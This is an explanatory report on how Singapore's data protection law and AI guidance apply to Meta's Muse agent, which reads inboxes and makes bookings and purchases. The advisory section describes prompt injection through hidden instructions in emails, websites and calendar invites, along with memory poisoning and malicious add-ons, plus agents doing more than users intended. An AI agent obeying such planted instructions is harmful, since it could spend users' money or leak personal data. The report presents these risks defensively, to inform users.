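# How Singapore's data protection and AI governance rules apply to Meta's Muse agent

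## What Muse does in Singapore and which rules are binding

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An AI agent, in this sense, is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. With a user's permission Muse reads email and calendars, opens web pages, fills in forms, sends messages and buys things. Meta released it in Singapore on 28 October 2026. (Muse Spark, confusingly, is the name of the model that Muse runs on.)

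No single Singaporean law covers everything Muse does. The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA) governs how companies handle the personal data that passes through Muse, while other statutes and court-made law govern purchases and harm. Most of what the authorities have written specifically about AI agents is voluntary guidance. Whether Muse "complies" therefore depends on which action is being assessed and whether the standard is a binding law or voluntary guidance.

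### The launch

Singapore was Muse's fourth market. Meta first released the agent in the United States and Canada on 8 September, then in Japan on 23 October (Koh, *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore*, 2026). Singapore is also Muse's first market in Southeast Asia (Hutchinson, *Meta’s Muse AI agents are now available to users in Singapore*, 2026). People there can download Muse from Apple's App Store or Google Play, or use it in a web browser. At the US launch, Meta offered Muse to people aged 18 and over and let them message it inside WhatsApp (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026).

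The free version has a weekly usage limit, which Meta says is enough for most of what people need. Heavier users can subscribe for between $22 and $139 (presumably Singapore dollars) to get more Muse credits, Koh reports. The two American plans cost US$20 and US$100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. The PDPA's duties apply whether or not the customer pays.

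Without any further set-up Muse can search the public web. It becomes more useful, and raises far more legal questions, once the user adds a Connector: a link that the user authorises between Muse and another service. Gmail, Instagram and Calendar are among the accounts people can open to it. For Singapore, Meta also signed up eight partners:

- the shopping sites Shopee and Lazada
- Grab, the ride-hailing and payments app
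- ShopBack, which pays shoppers cashback on purchases from other merchants
- Singapore Airlines
- the travel-booking companies Agoda, Klook and Trip.com

Not all of these worked on the first day. Koh wrote that users would be able to connect them "progressively", and CNA's *Meta launches Muse AI agent in Singapore* (2026) likewise reported that some connector features would follow after launch. ShopBack announced its Connector on 28 October itself, according to FinWave Japan's *ShopBackがMetaのAI「Muse」と接続、シンガポールでキャッシュバック付き買い物支援* (2026). Agoda announced one for Singapore and Japan on 30 October. It described itself as the first travel platform in the region with an active Muse Connector, which implies that Singapore Airlines, Klook and Trip.com did not have active ones before then. Agoda sells flights, but its announcement mentions only discovering destinations, booking hotels and managing itineraries.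 Anyone looking into a particular transaction would therefore need to check what the Connector could do on that date.

Without a Connector, Muse can still try to use a company's site through its own browser, for example to compare prices or reserve a restaurant table. A Connector adds the company's agreement, which matters because some companies act against outside agents. Koh reports that Amazon, JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and Amtrak all block them, and Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use them.

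Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October that shopping was the most common use of Muse. More than a quarter of users had asked it for help finding deals and making purchases, and the average purchase was more than $200, Hutchinson reports. Those figures predate the Singapore launch, so they cover only users in other countries.

### How Meta says Muse works

Meta described Muse's design in *Introducing Muse* (2026), its US launch announcement, and repeated the main promises in Singapore. These are Meta's claims about its own product.

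Each user gets a virtual machine, which is a computer that exists in software and behaves like a separate physical one. Meta calls it Muse Secure VM and runs it in Meta's cloud, not on the user's phone. It holds the agent, the agent's browser, the user's data and the credentials for any services the user has connected. Meta says that no other user's agent can reach it. Meta also announced Muse Confidential VM, planned for later in 2026, which would encrypt everything on the machine with a key that only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". This suggests that Meta has some means of access to the ordinary version.

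A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine as Muse but separately from it. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Axios reports that Muse can propose an action, which Sentinel then allows, blocks or refers to the user. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether a permission already on file covers whatever is about to leave the machine. Sentinel's decisions therefore depend heavily on what the user agreed to earlier, perhaps weeks earlier.

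Passwords and card details, including passwords a user types directly into Muse's browser, go into secure storage. Meta says Muse can use them "without seeing them". Such an arrangement is meant to stop a language model from repeating passwords by keeping them out of the text it processes.

Users also decide how much Muse may do with each account. For example, they choose whether it can only read email or also send it. Koh explains that under a read-only setting, Muse can't send messages, modify files or make purchases. According to Axios, users can also limit a permission to a single task, service or transaction, or to a period of time.

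Meta told Singapore users that Muse will always ask before it makes a purchase or sends an email, so each of these needs its own approval at the time. For lower-risk tasks, users can authorise a whole class of actions in advance, and Muse then goes ahead without asking again. Meta's executives told Axios that Muse doesn't ask about everything because people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex, which defeats the purpose.

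Meta adds that users can see a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do, disconnect a service whenever they like, and tell Muse to forget things it has learned. It separately promises to keep conversations away from its advertising systems and to let users opt out of AI training. It also warns users when they register that Muse may make mistakes.

### One flight, from email to payment

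In this invented example, Mei Ling, who lives in Singapore, has given Muse read-only access to her Gmail and connected her ShopBack account with permission to buy. Her cousin in Tokyo has emailed her the dates of a family wedding in December and mentioned that their uncle is recovering from surgery. Mei Ling types, "Find me a flight for the wedding dates in my cousin's email, and book it." Her request is similar to ShopBack's own sample request, reported by FinWave Japan, for a December flight to Tokyo with the cashback included. The steps below show where the data goes, following what Meta and ShopBack have described.

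1. **Connecting the accounts: data stored.** Before any of this, Mei Ling signed in to Gmail and ShopBack. For ShopBack she could pick it from Muse's connector screen or type "Connect ShopBack" into the chat. Her credentials went into storage on the virtual machine. From that moment a computer in Meta's cloud has held the means of entering her accounts, though she hadn't yet asked for anything.

2. **Finding the email: data read.** Muse searches the inbox. Siew (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent goes live in Singapore as concerns deepen*, describes the agent as burrowing through a user's data, "from his e-mail to his apps", to get a task done. A search for the cousin's message can turn up other messages too, from people who have never heard of Muse. When Muse opens the right one it reads the whole text, the uncle's surgery included. If she has connected her calendar it may look there as well.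 In Koh's test, Muse noticed an overseas trip in the reporter's iPhone calendar and flagged the visa requirements and the digital arrival card.

3. **Keeping the details: data stored.** The dates, and perhaps more of the email, are now on the virtual machine. Meta says Muse remembers what matters to a person and can act on a detail that the person mentioned only once, so the wedding may stay in its memory long after the flight. Mei Ling can tell it to forget.

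4. **Searching for flights: data sent out.** Muse passes a query to ShopBack, and Sentinel checks it on the way. The query needs a destination and dates. It has no need of the cousin's name or the uncle's health, and keeping such details in is the sort of job an outgoing check exists to do. Muse then compares offers from ShopBack's travel partners, shows each price with the cashback included, and produces a tracking link for the booking.

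5. **Booking: data sent out, and an action taken.** Mei Ling picks a flight. She can follow the link and finish the booking herself, or she can approve it and let Muse finish. If she chooses the latter, Muse fills in the seller's form with her name, her contact details and whatever travel-document details the seller requires. The purchase is with the merchant, FinWave Japan reports, and not with ShopBack.

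6. **Paying: data sent out, and an action taken.** Meta says Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link generates a card number that works once, so the seller never receives the real one. It also covers eligible purchases against loss, damage and price drops, and offers a return guarantee. Meta announced all this for the US, and a buyer in Singapore shouldn't assume that the same card or the same cover applies.

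7. **Afterwards: data read and stored again.** The confirmation lands in Gmail, where Muse can read it, and the booking joins Muse's record of what it has done. ShopBack credits the cashback once it has confirmed the purchase. If Mei Ling wants the flight in her calendar, Muse needs permission to write there as well as read.

By the end, at least five companies have handled some of the data: Google, Meta, ShopBack, the ticket seller and the payment provider. Meta promises to ask the user for approval before the purchase, at steps 5 and 6. By then Muse has already read the cousin's email and sent the dates to ShopBack. Unless Sentinel stopped to ask, Muse did both under the permissions from step 1. The cousin and the uncle gave no permission at any step.

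### Which rules have legal force

Singapore still appears to have no general AI statute like the one the European Union adopted in 2024. Parliament has legislated on narrow uses of AI, such as deepfakes of election candidates. For other uses, *Singapore grows AI ecosystem for real world deployment*, from the government's Economic Development Board (EDB), describes a "practical, risk-based approach" that the state works out with industry instead of "top-down" regulation. The EDB document states policy and doesn't survey Singapore's laws, but the 2026 documents most directly relevant to Muse fit that approach, since they either interpret existing law or make recommendations.

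The rules that matter for Muse fall into four ranks.

| Kind of rule | Main examples for Muse | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes, and regulations under them | PDPA; Electronic Transactions Act 2010; Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act 2003 | Parliament; ministers and agencies make the regulations | Binding |
| Guidelines that interpret a statute | Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI, 20 July 2026 (the Generative AI Guidelines) | Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) | Not binding in themselves, but they show how the PDPC reads the PDPA |
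| Voluntary frameworks | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, version 1.0 January 2026, version 1.5 May 2026 (the Agentic AI Framework) | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | None; a company can decline to follow it |
| Advice to the public | Joint advisory on personal AI agents, 6 November 2026 | Cyber Security Agency (CSA), Government Technology Agency (GovTech) and IMDA | None; it addresses users and puts no duty on Meta |

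Judges' decisions also belong in the top rank. Much of Singapore's law on contracts, negligence and agents (here meaning people who act for others) comes from the courts, and it binds Meta and its users as firmly as an Act does. If Muse passed the uncle's medical news to an airline, the PDPC could investigate Meta under the PDPA. If Muse bought the ticket without asking, Meta would have broken its own promise, but contract law, which the PDPC does not enforce, would determine whether Mei Ling had to pay for the flight.

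The Generative AI Guidelines set out how the PDPC will interpret the PDPA, which gives it the power to publish such guidelines. A company that departs from them doesn't break the law by that fact alone, and a court could read the Act differently on appeal. But the PDPC also investigates complaints and imposes penalties under the PDPA, so a company that ignores the guidelines is relying on the PDPC changing its interpretation or losing in court.

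No regulator enforces IMDA's Agentic AI Framework, but it could still matter indirectly. The PDPA requires "reasonable" security arrangements and negligence law requires reasonable care, so a lawyer could cite the framework as evidence of what a reasonable company does, though this argument is not settled law. IMDA's May 2026 discussion paper on who is liable when AI agents cause harm (the Legal responsibility paper) carries even less weight because its purpose is to explore the question.

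The agency named on a document's cover is a poor guide to whether the document is binding, because the PDPA designates IMDA as the PDPC. The same statutory board enforces the binding Act as the PDPC and publishes voluntary frameworks as IMDA.

The bottom rank includes more agencies. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) handles national cybersecurity, and GovTech builds the government's digital services. CSA (2026) published the joint advisory nine days after Muse arrived. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* that its main advice is for people to connect only the apps they need and restrict access to sensitive accounts. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the central bank and financial regulator. Its chief, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers against giving agents their financial logins, according to Goh (2026) in *Don’t give AI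 agents your financial accounts login details*. MAS can make binding rules for banks, but this warning to consumers isn't binding.

### The PDPA in outline

The PDPA protects personal data, meaning data, true or false, about an individual whom an organisation can identify from that data alone or together with other information it has or is likely to have. An email address that contains a name qualifies, as does a remark about a cousin's uncle if the reader can tell who he is. The Act binds every "organisation", including companies formed abroad with no office in Singapore, so it would still apply to Meta if Meta ran Muse from another country. It exempts public agencies and puts no data-protection duties on individuals acting in a personal or domestic capacity, such as Mei Ling when she plans a trip to a wedding. An organisation that handles data for its own purposes has the full set of duties.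 The PDPC calls the main ones Consent, Purpose Limitation, Notification (telling people what their data is for), Access and Correction, Accuracy, Protection (reasonable security), Retention Limitation (not keeping data without a reason), Transfer Limitation (comparable protection when data goes abroad), Data Breach Notification and Accountability. A "data intermediary", which processes data on behalf of another organisation, has far fewer duties. It must protect the data, stop keeping it once it is no longer needed, and tell the other organisation about a breach. The same company can be an organisation for one activity and a data intermediary for another.

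## What Singapore's authorities have said since the launch

Singapore's main official response to Muse so far is a joint advisory that CSA, GovTech and IMDA issued on 6 November 2026, with five safety steps for people who use personal AI agents. No Singaporean regulator appears to have said publicly whether Muse complies with the PDPA or announced an investigation into it.

### How the joint advisory relates to Muse

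The advisory covers personal AI agents in general and lists Muse as an example. According to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026), it names five agents: Dots, Hermes, Muse, Grok Bot and OpenClaw.

EconoTimes, a small news site, also reports that an annex to the advisory uses Muse to illustrate an agent's settings. The agencies reportedly say there that the example neither endorses Muse nor assesses its privacy or security. If so, neither Meta nor its critics can cite the annex as an official judgment of Muse. None of the other coverage mentions the annex, so its wording is best checked in the advisory itself, which CSA's website links to.

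The link between the advisory and Muse's launch comes from the press. Lee wrote that the advisory "follows" the launch, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore mentions neither Muse nor Meta on the web page announcing the advisory.

In general, the agencies warn people not to trust an agent as they would a human assistant. An agent with broad access may expose sensitive information, make mistakes or do more than its user intended. Some also keep working in the background when nobody is watching.

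### The five steps

**1. The agencies advise users to limit what the agent can access.** They recommend connecting only the accounts a task needs and, where possible, restricting the agent to particular folders or information within them. They suggest starting with less sensitive material, such as a secondary email account, to learn how the agent works. They advise against connecting banking, government or healthcare accounts, and tell people to check with their employer before connecting a work account. Mei Ling, from the earlier example, could have forwarded her cousin's email to a secondary account and connected only that account. Muse would still have read about the uncle's surgery, but it couldn't have searched the rest of her correspondence.

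Under the same step, the agencies advise users not to give an agent passwords, card details or one-time passwords (OTPs), the short codes that services send to confirm a login, or any documents or messages that contain them. Many services send OTPs by email, and Lee reports that an agent connected to that inbox may be able to read them. A read-only setting doesn't solve this, because reading a code is enough to expose it. The agencies suggest using a separate email account for authentication messages from sensitive services. For Singpass, the national digital identity that people use to log in to government services, they recommend passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key. They also advise users to complete the Singpass login themselves and refuse any authentication request they didn't expect.

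This advice is hard to reconcile with Muse's design. Meta built secure storage for passwords and card details, but someone who followed the advice strictly wouldn't give them to Muse at all. The advice covers every personal agent, though, so it isn't evidence that Meta's storage fails. Mei Ling could comply by letting Muse find the flight and then paying on the seller's site herself.

**2. Stay in control of important actions.** The agencies recommend starting with read-only or other limited permissions. They want an agent to ask first whenever a step could have serious effects, for instance before it posts something in public, messages someone, or shares or deletes a file. They advise people to approve each action individually, avoid options such as "always allow", and check the details of high-risk transactions.

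Meta's promise to Singapore users is narrower than this, covering only purchases and emails. It is unclear from Meta's public description whether deleting a file or posting on Instagram is a lower-risk task that users can approve in advance, so users who want to follow the advice need to check the setting for each Connector.

The agencies also tell users not to rely solely on instructions typed into the chat, because agents may not follow them consistently. A language model processes "never send anything without asking me" along with the rest of its input, and other text can override it. But if Muse has no permission to send email from an account, the request should fail regardless of the model's output. The agencies recommend using the connected service's settings as well as the agent's own. Mei Ling, for example, could remove Muse's access from her Google account, which wouldn't depend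 on Muse or Sentinel working properly.

The agencies advise users to check the activity record regularly and revoke permissions they no longer need. They advise this because agents may behave inconsistently even on similar tasks. A few successful bookings are therefore weak grounds for letting Muse make the next one unsupervised.

**3. Understand how the provider uses the information.** Providers and their partners may process and store whatever an agent obtains from connected accounts. Users should find out:

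- what the provider collects and who receives it
- how long the provider keeps it, and what happens to it after the user disconnects an account
- whether the provider uses it to train AI models or personalise advertisements, and which settings change that

The agencies also note that many agents have persistent memory and can build profiles "of you and your contacts". They advise users to review that memory and delete anything inaccurate or unwanted. Disconnecting Gmail from Muse may therefore not remove the information Muse has saved from it.

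**4. Watch for scams and malicious instructions.** This step is mostly about prompt injection, in which someone tries to trick an agent into following instructions hidden in material it reads. The agencies say these instructions can be hidden in websites, emails, calendar invitations, documents and images. They could lead an agent to buy something, transfer money or reveal personal data without the user asking. A stranger could try this on Muse by emailing a user who has connected an inbox to it.

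The agencies advise users to watch the agent while it browses, control who can give it instructions, use strong authentication, and get agents and add-ons only from trusted sources. But they say the best protection is "to limit what your agent can see or do". The first two steps are therefore the main defence here too, because most users cannot spot a hidden instruction before the agent reads it.

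**5. Effects on other people.** Emails and shared files contain information about family, friends and colleagues. AsiaOne reports that the agencies advise users to consider whether those people would be comfortable with an agent accessing or sharing it, and to delete details the agent doesn't need. Mei Ling could ask Muse to forget the uncle's surgery once it has the wedding dates. The agencies also want users to tell recipients when an agent has written or sent a message, and not to instruct agents to bypass paywalls or login requirements.

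### What to do when something goes wrong

Taken together, the accounts in Lee and AsiaOne give this procedure:

1. Stop the agent.
2. Disconnect the affected accounts and change their passwords.
3. Look for changes nobody in the household made, such as payments, altered settings or new email forwarding rules.
4. Save the agent's activity records, and only then delete suspicious memories, add-ons or scheduled tasks.
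5. Tell anyone the incident has affected.

Forwarding rules are easy to overlook. A rule that copies incoming mail to a stranger is a setting in the email account, so it keeps working after the user disconnects the agent. The fourth step matters for any later claim because the activity record may be the best evidence of whether the user approved an action.

People who suspect a scam can call the ScamShield Helpline on 1799 at any hour. The Singpass Helpdesk, on 6335 3533, handles compromised Singpass accounts. CSA's incident team, SingCERT, takes reports of hacked devices and accounts through its Cyber Aid form. Complaints that Meta itself has mishandled personal data go to the PDPC.

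### Who is responsible, and the advisory's legal force

The agencies say users "remain responsible" for how they use AI agents, including what the agents do on their behalf, and "may also be held liable", depending on the circumstances and the applicable laws.

The second statement describes only a possibility under existing law, and the advisory can't create new liability. Contract law governs the purchases, and negligence law might cover harm to other people. Neither statement releases Meta from its own duties, and when a user is responsible for an action, others may be too.

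The steps do not bind users or Meta, but they could come up in a dispute. Suppose Mei Ling saved her banking password in Muse and money then disappeared from her account. Her bank might cite the advisory as evidence that she had been careless. Someone suing Meta might also cite it to show that prompt injection was a foreseeable risk by November 2026. A court could give either argument little weight.

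### How the advice developed from May to November

CSA had already issued an advisory on OpenClaw, one of the five named agents, on 28 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw*. The advisory is for both individuals and organisations that deploy the agent.

According to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*, CSA was worried about unpatched software flaws, weak access controls and malicious "skills", which are add-ons that give the agent new abilities. It also described memory poisoning, where an attacker plants something in the agent's stored memory that affects later tasks. CSA advised individuals to keep the open-source version off devices that hold sensitive data, run it under an account with as few privileges as possible, install updates promptly, and require human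 approval for high-risk actions. Drawing on an IMDA case study, it added that giving OpenClaw broader capabilities "should be an intentional decision" and not the result of overlooked default settings.

CSA gave organisations a longer list of measures. It wanted them to give each agent a narrow job and its own regularly changed credentials, keep permanent logs, and test before deployment how the agent might fail. It also wanted them to restore the system from a known clean version after a compromise.

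Some of the May advice doesn't apply to Muse. Mei Ling can't choose which machine Muse runs on, because Meta runs it in its own cloud, where Meta must keep the system patched. She still controls which accounts Muse can enter and what it may do in them, and the November advisory concentrates on those controls.

On 28 July, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and the Infocomm Media Development Authority published *Safe & Secure Use of Generative AI for Individuals*, which covers generative AI more broadly. Its three parts advise people to protect personal information, verify what the tools produce, and maintain healthy boundaries with them. The agencies told people to avoid disclosing their full name, address, identity card number, and financial or medical records. They also told people to read the terms of service, and otherwise to assume that the provider can see everything they share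 and may train models on their conversations.

That advice works less well for Muse than for a chatbot, where the user decides what to type. Muse can't book a flight without the passenger's full name, and it can find medical details in an inbox even if nobody typed them into a chat. The July text also treats it as a red flag when an app requests permissions that don't match its function. Muse's function is to act across a person's accounts, so almost any permission would match. Even so, the agencies gave trip itineraries as an example of something people can delegate to AI, as opposed to important life decisions. The November advisory adds the advice on agents that was missing, which covers limiting access, approving actions and considering other people's information.

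The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the July advice, though written for individuals, is also relevant to organisations, which should consider whether their policies and training cover the same risks. An employer could also check its policies and training against the November advisory, and could start by setting a rule on whether staff may connect work email to Muse.

### Other official statements up to early December

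| Authority | Relevant public statements | Anything on Muse itself? |
|---|---|---|
| CSA, GovTech and IMDA | Joint advisory, 6 November | Yes, as an example, reportedly with no assessment |
| PDPC | Generative AI Guidelines, 20 July | None found |
| Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) | Statements on AI agents in October and November | None found |
| Parliament | Debate on digital identity for AI agents, 4 November | None found in news summaries |
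| MAS | Its chief's warning about financial logins | Not established |
| Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS) | None identified | Not established |

"Not established" means that MAS or CCCS may have published something about Muse. Anyone who needs to rely on their having said nothing would need to confirm that with them directly. CCCS is relevant because it deals with unfair practices towards consumers, which could include misleading claims about what an agent does.

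The PDPC's silence doesn't amount to approval. The PDPC can investigate a company without announcing it, and by early December Muse had been available in Singapore for less than six weeks. The PDPC almost certainly knows about Muse, because it is the same body as IMDA, which helped issue the joint advisory.

MDDI, the ministry responsible for digital policy, set out its general position in October, when Muse was already on sale in North America. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that its minister, Josephine Teo, said Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. No cyberattack on government agencies by an unsupervised AI agent had been reported at that point. The next day, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reported the ministry's view that its existing guidelines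 already cover agents. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for increasingly autonomous systems. For now, then, a company launching an agent works under the existing rules and guidance while the ministry decides whether to change them.

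On 4 November, a week after the launch, member of parliament Tin Pei Ling raised an adjournment motion on AI agents. Such a motion lets a member speak on a subject and get a reply from the government. Tin argued that agents need to be identifiable and accountable because they act on people's behalf, according to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026). The kind of identity system she wants could help a seller tell whether Muse or Mei Ling was placing an order. Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state at MDDI, replied that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and international partners, AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports. As reported, her reply did not commit the government to a particular rule or date.

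### The UK regulator's statement

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has been more direct. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), dated 24 November, chief executive Paul Arnold said that before the UK launch the regulator had been clear with Meta about its legal responsibilities. He singled out the requirement that users "and the wider public" can meaningfully understand and control how Muse uses their personal data.

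Arnold also announced that Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, meant to let the ICO scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. The statement doesn't specify what Meta has to report, how often, or whether any of it will be public. Because the scheme is voluntary, it is unclear what would happen if Meta stopped taking part, though UK data protection law would still bind the company. Arnold said that Meta is responsible for making sure Muse complies with that law, but he didn't say that it does.

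Neither Meta nor the Singapore authorities appear to have announced a similar arrangement for Singapore. The PDPC may have spoken to Meta privately, as the ICO did before the UK launch, but there is no public sign of it. Koh's launch-day report quotes Meta's promises but no Singaporean regulator.

The two countries' statements also differ on who should protect people who don't use Muse. Arnold put the responsibility on Meta, and his "wider public" would include someone like Mei Ling's cousin. Singapore's joint advisory asks users such as Mei Ling to consider whether someone like her cousin would mind.

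## Reading email: who owes duties and whose consent is needed

When Muse reads a private inbox, Meta probably owes the PDPA's full set of duties for at least part of what Muse does with the data, and the user owes none. The user can consent for herself but generally not for the people who have written to her, so Meta needs another legal ground for handling what they wrote. The Act contains some that might fit, but neither the PDPC nor a Singapore court appears to have applied any of them to a personal AI agent.

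### Organisations, data intermediaries and private individuals

Section 2(1) of the PDPA defines an "organisation" as any individual, company or other body of persons, local or foreign. It defines a "data intermediary" as an organisation that processes personal data on behalf of another organisation, other than as its employee. Its definition of "processing" covers almost any operation on data, including holding, retrieving, combining and transmitting it.

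Individuals count as organisations too, so Mei Ling is one. She is free of the duties only because section 4(1)(a) exempts personal or domestic activity, and the exemption depends on what she is doing at the time. If she sold handbags on Instagram and had Muse answer customers' emails, she would be running a business and would owe her customers the same duties as any other shop.

Under section 4(2), a data intermediary has only the duties on security (section 24), retention (section 25) and telling the organisation it works for about a breach (section 26C(3)(a)). To qualify, it must process the data on behalf of the other organisation and for that organisation's purposes, under a contract made or evidenced in writing. If it also uses the data for its own purposes, it has the full duties of an ordinary organisation for that use.

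The PDPA's definition of an organisation includes foreign companies such as Meta but doesn't specify where the activity must take place, and the Act has no detailed territorial clause like the one in the European Union's data protection regulation. In its general guidelines on the Act, the PDPC refers to activities involving personal data in Singapore. Muse fetches email from Google's servers to a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and both may be abroad, so Meta could argue that it collects the data outside Singapore. That argument would be hard to win, because Meta released the app to people in Singapore and the app collects data at their request.

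### Which Meta company provides Muse

Neither Meta's US announcement nor Koh's launch-day report names the company that contracts with Muse users in Singapore. Koh quotes Nicole Tan, the managing director of Meta Singapore, but that doesn't establish that Meta Singapore runs the product.

The answer should be in the terms and privacy notice that a user in Singapore accepts at registration. Anyone assessing Muse should save dated copies of both and look for:

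- the name of the contracting company, and of any other Meta company that receives the data
- whether Meta undertakes to process the contents of connected accounts only on the user's instructions
- the purposes Meta lists for itself, such as improving its products
- any promise by the user that she has permission to share other people's data

Even if the terms described Meta as acting on Mei Ling's behalf, it would be an organisation when it used her emails to improve its models. If she promised Meta that everyone in her inbox had agreed, that would not count as consent from any of them, though it might give Meta a claim against her if the promise was false.

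### Model provider, system provider and system deployer

In the Generative AI Guidelines, the PDPC divides companies by what they contribute to an AI product. *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development*, a summary of the final text by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, lists three roles. Model providers develop AI models and make them available. System providers develop systems built on those models and make them available, and system deployers use such systems, or enable others to use them, "under their authority". These roles supplement the Act's own categories and help determine whether a company is an organisation or a data intermediary for a particular activity.

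Meta is a model provider because it developed Muse Spark. According to a law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), model providers owe all PDPA duties when they process personal data to develop models, including data they collect from downstream products. Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026), which covers the June draft, gives users' prompts and inputs as examples of such data.

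Running a finished model is different. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, reports in its *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* that the draft classed a model provider as a data intermediary when it performs inference on behalf of users. Inference means putting new material through a trained model to get an output, which happens each time Muse reads an email. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' summary, the final Guidelines still recognise that model providers may process data on behalf of those downstream.

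It is less clear whether Meta is also a system provider, a role that covers companies that build bespoke systems for customers or sell off-the-shelf ones. Meta sells subscriptions to Muse, which looks like selling an off-the-shelf system. But it also runs every user's copy in its own cloud, and DSCI notes that the draft left out systems that a company both develops and deploys in-house. The PDPC seems to have had in mind businesses that buy AI from other businesses, whereas Mei Ling gets Muse directly from Meta.

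This matters most for the system deployer, because the PDPC gives deployers primary responsibility for ensuring that a system meets the PDPA's requirements. Mei Ling fits part of the definition because she uses Muse and decides which accounts it can enter. But if she were the only deployer, primary responsibility would fall on someone who has no duties under the Act. Meta fits the definition better because it enables people to use the system and sets the conditions for using it. It hosts the agent, writes the default settings and built Sentinel, which controls what leaves the machine.

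According to Rajah & Tann Asia, the PDPC has confirmed that one company can hold several roles and must then have policies and practices for each. The most natural reading is that Meta is both the model provider and the system deployer for consumer use of Muse, and possibly the system provider as well. As a deployer, it should specify why it processes personal data and how much it needs, and keep track of the new kinds of data the product creates. In the draft, these included prompts, outputs and records of what an agent has done.

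### Whether Meta acts for itself or for the user

There is a case for treating Meta as Mei Ling's data intermediary. An intermediary works for "another organisation", an individual can be an organisation, and section 2(1) does not require that individual to owe duties under the Act. Mei Ling chose to connect Gmail, set the level of access and asked for the flight. Her data sits on a machine that, according to Meta, no other user's agent can reach. On this view, Meta resembles a company that rents out storage, although its machine does much more than store data. The PDPC's treatment of inference in the draft Guidelines also supports this view. If Meta releases its planned version that only the user can decrypt, the argument will get stronger, because a company that can't read an email can do little with it for its own purposes.

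But Meta decides much that a storage company doesn't, including how Muse searches, what it remembers and when it sends unprompted messages. In Koh's test, Muse monitored weather forecasts and sent reminders to bring an umbrella without being asked. Meta would answer that reminders still serve the user's purposes. It can't easily say the same about training its models on people's interactions, which it does unless they opt out. Meta is an organisation for that use, so the argument that it is an intermediary can cover only its other uses of the data.

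The structure of the Act is also a ground for objection. Under section 4(3), an organisation that uses an intermediary owes the same duties as if it had processed the data itself, so Parliament could relieve intermediaries of most duties and someone would still owe them. But when the intermediary works for a private individual, section 4(1)(a) exempts that individual too, and nobody needs a lawful ground for handling the friend's or the cousin's data. A court might hesitate to read the Act as allowing this for a service as large as Muse. It might equally decide that the words are clear, that intermediaries still owe the security and retention duties, and that closing the gap is up to Parliament.

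The UK's data protection regulation also exempts personal and household activities, but one of its recitals states that it still applies to companies that provide the means for those activities. The PDPA has no equivalent statement, so the ICO's statement on Muse, which places responsibility on "any organisation developing or deploying AI agents", is a limited guide to Singapore law.

The practical difference between the two readings is large:

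| PDPA duty | If Meta is an organisation | If Meta is only the user's data intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, or an exception (sections 13 to 17) | Applies for users and for people who write to them | Doesn't apply |
| Appropriate purpose and notice (sections 18 and 20) | Applies, though some exceptions remove the need for notice | Doesn't apply |
| Access and correction (sections 21 and 22) | Meta must answer requests unless an exception applies | Doesn't apply |
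| Security and retention (sections 24 and 25) | Applies | Applies |
| Transfer abroad (section 26) | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Data breaches (sections 26A to 26E) | Meta assesses the breach and may have to notify the PDPC and the people affected | Meta tells the user, who has no duty to tell anyone else |

For now, it is safer to assume that Meta is an organisation for everything Muse does with a personal inbox. Meta is certainly one for some uses, and to be treated as an intermediary for others, it would have to show, activity by activity, that it processed an email only for the user's purposes. Someone who starts by assuming that Meta is an intermediary could overlook most of the Act's requirements.

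### Google, ShopBack and other connected services

Each service that Muse reaches through a Connector has to be assessed separately under the PDPA. ShopBack uses a flight query from Muse to find offers, track the purchase and pay cashback to its own customer, so it is an organisation for that data rather than Meta's data intermediary. The airline or travel agency that takes Mei Ling's passport details is also an organisation. Meta needs a ground for disclosing data to each of them, and Mei Ling's instruction to search for a flight supplies one for her own details.

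Google's developer policy requires outside apps' requests for user data to be "clear and understandable" and allows access to Gmail only for approved kinds of use, such as email clients. If an app breaks the policy, Google can restrict or remove it without waiting for a regulator. These are contractual conditions between Google and the developer, so meeting them doesn't prove that Meta complies with the PDPA.

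### When the inbox belongs to an employer

If Mei Ling connects her work account so that Muse can arrange client meetings, she is no longer acting in a personal capacity. Section 4(1)(b) exempts employees acting in the course of their employment, but the employer remains bound. Under section 53(1), what an employee does in the course of employment also counts as the employer's act, even if the employer did not know about it or approve it.

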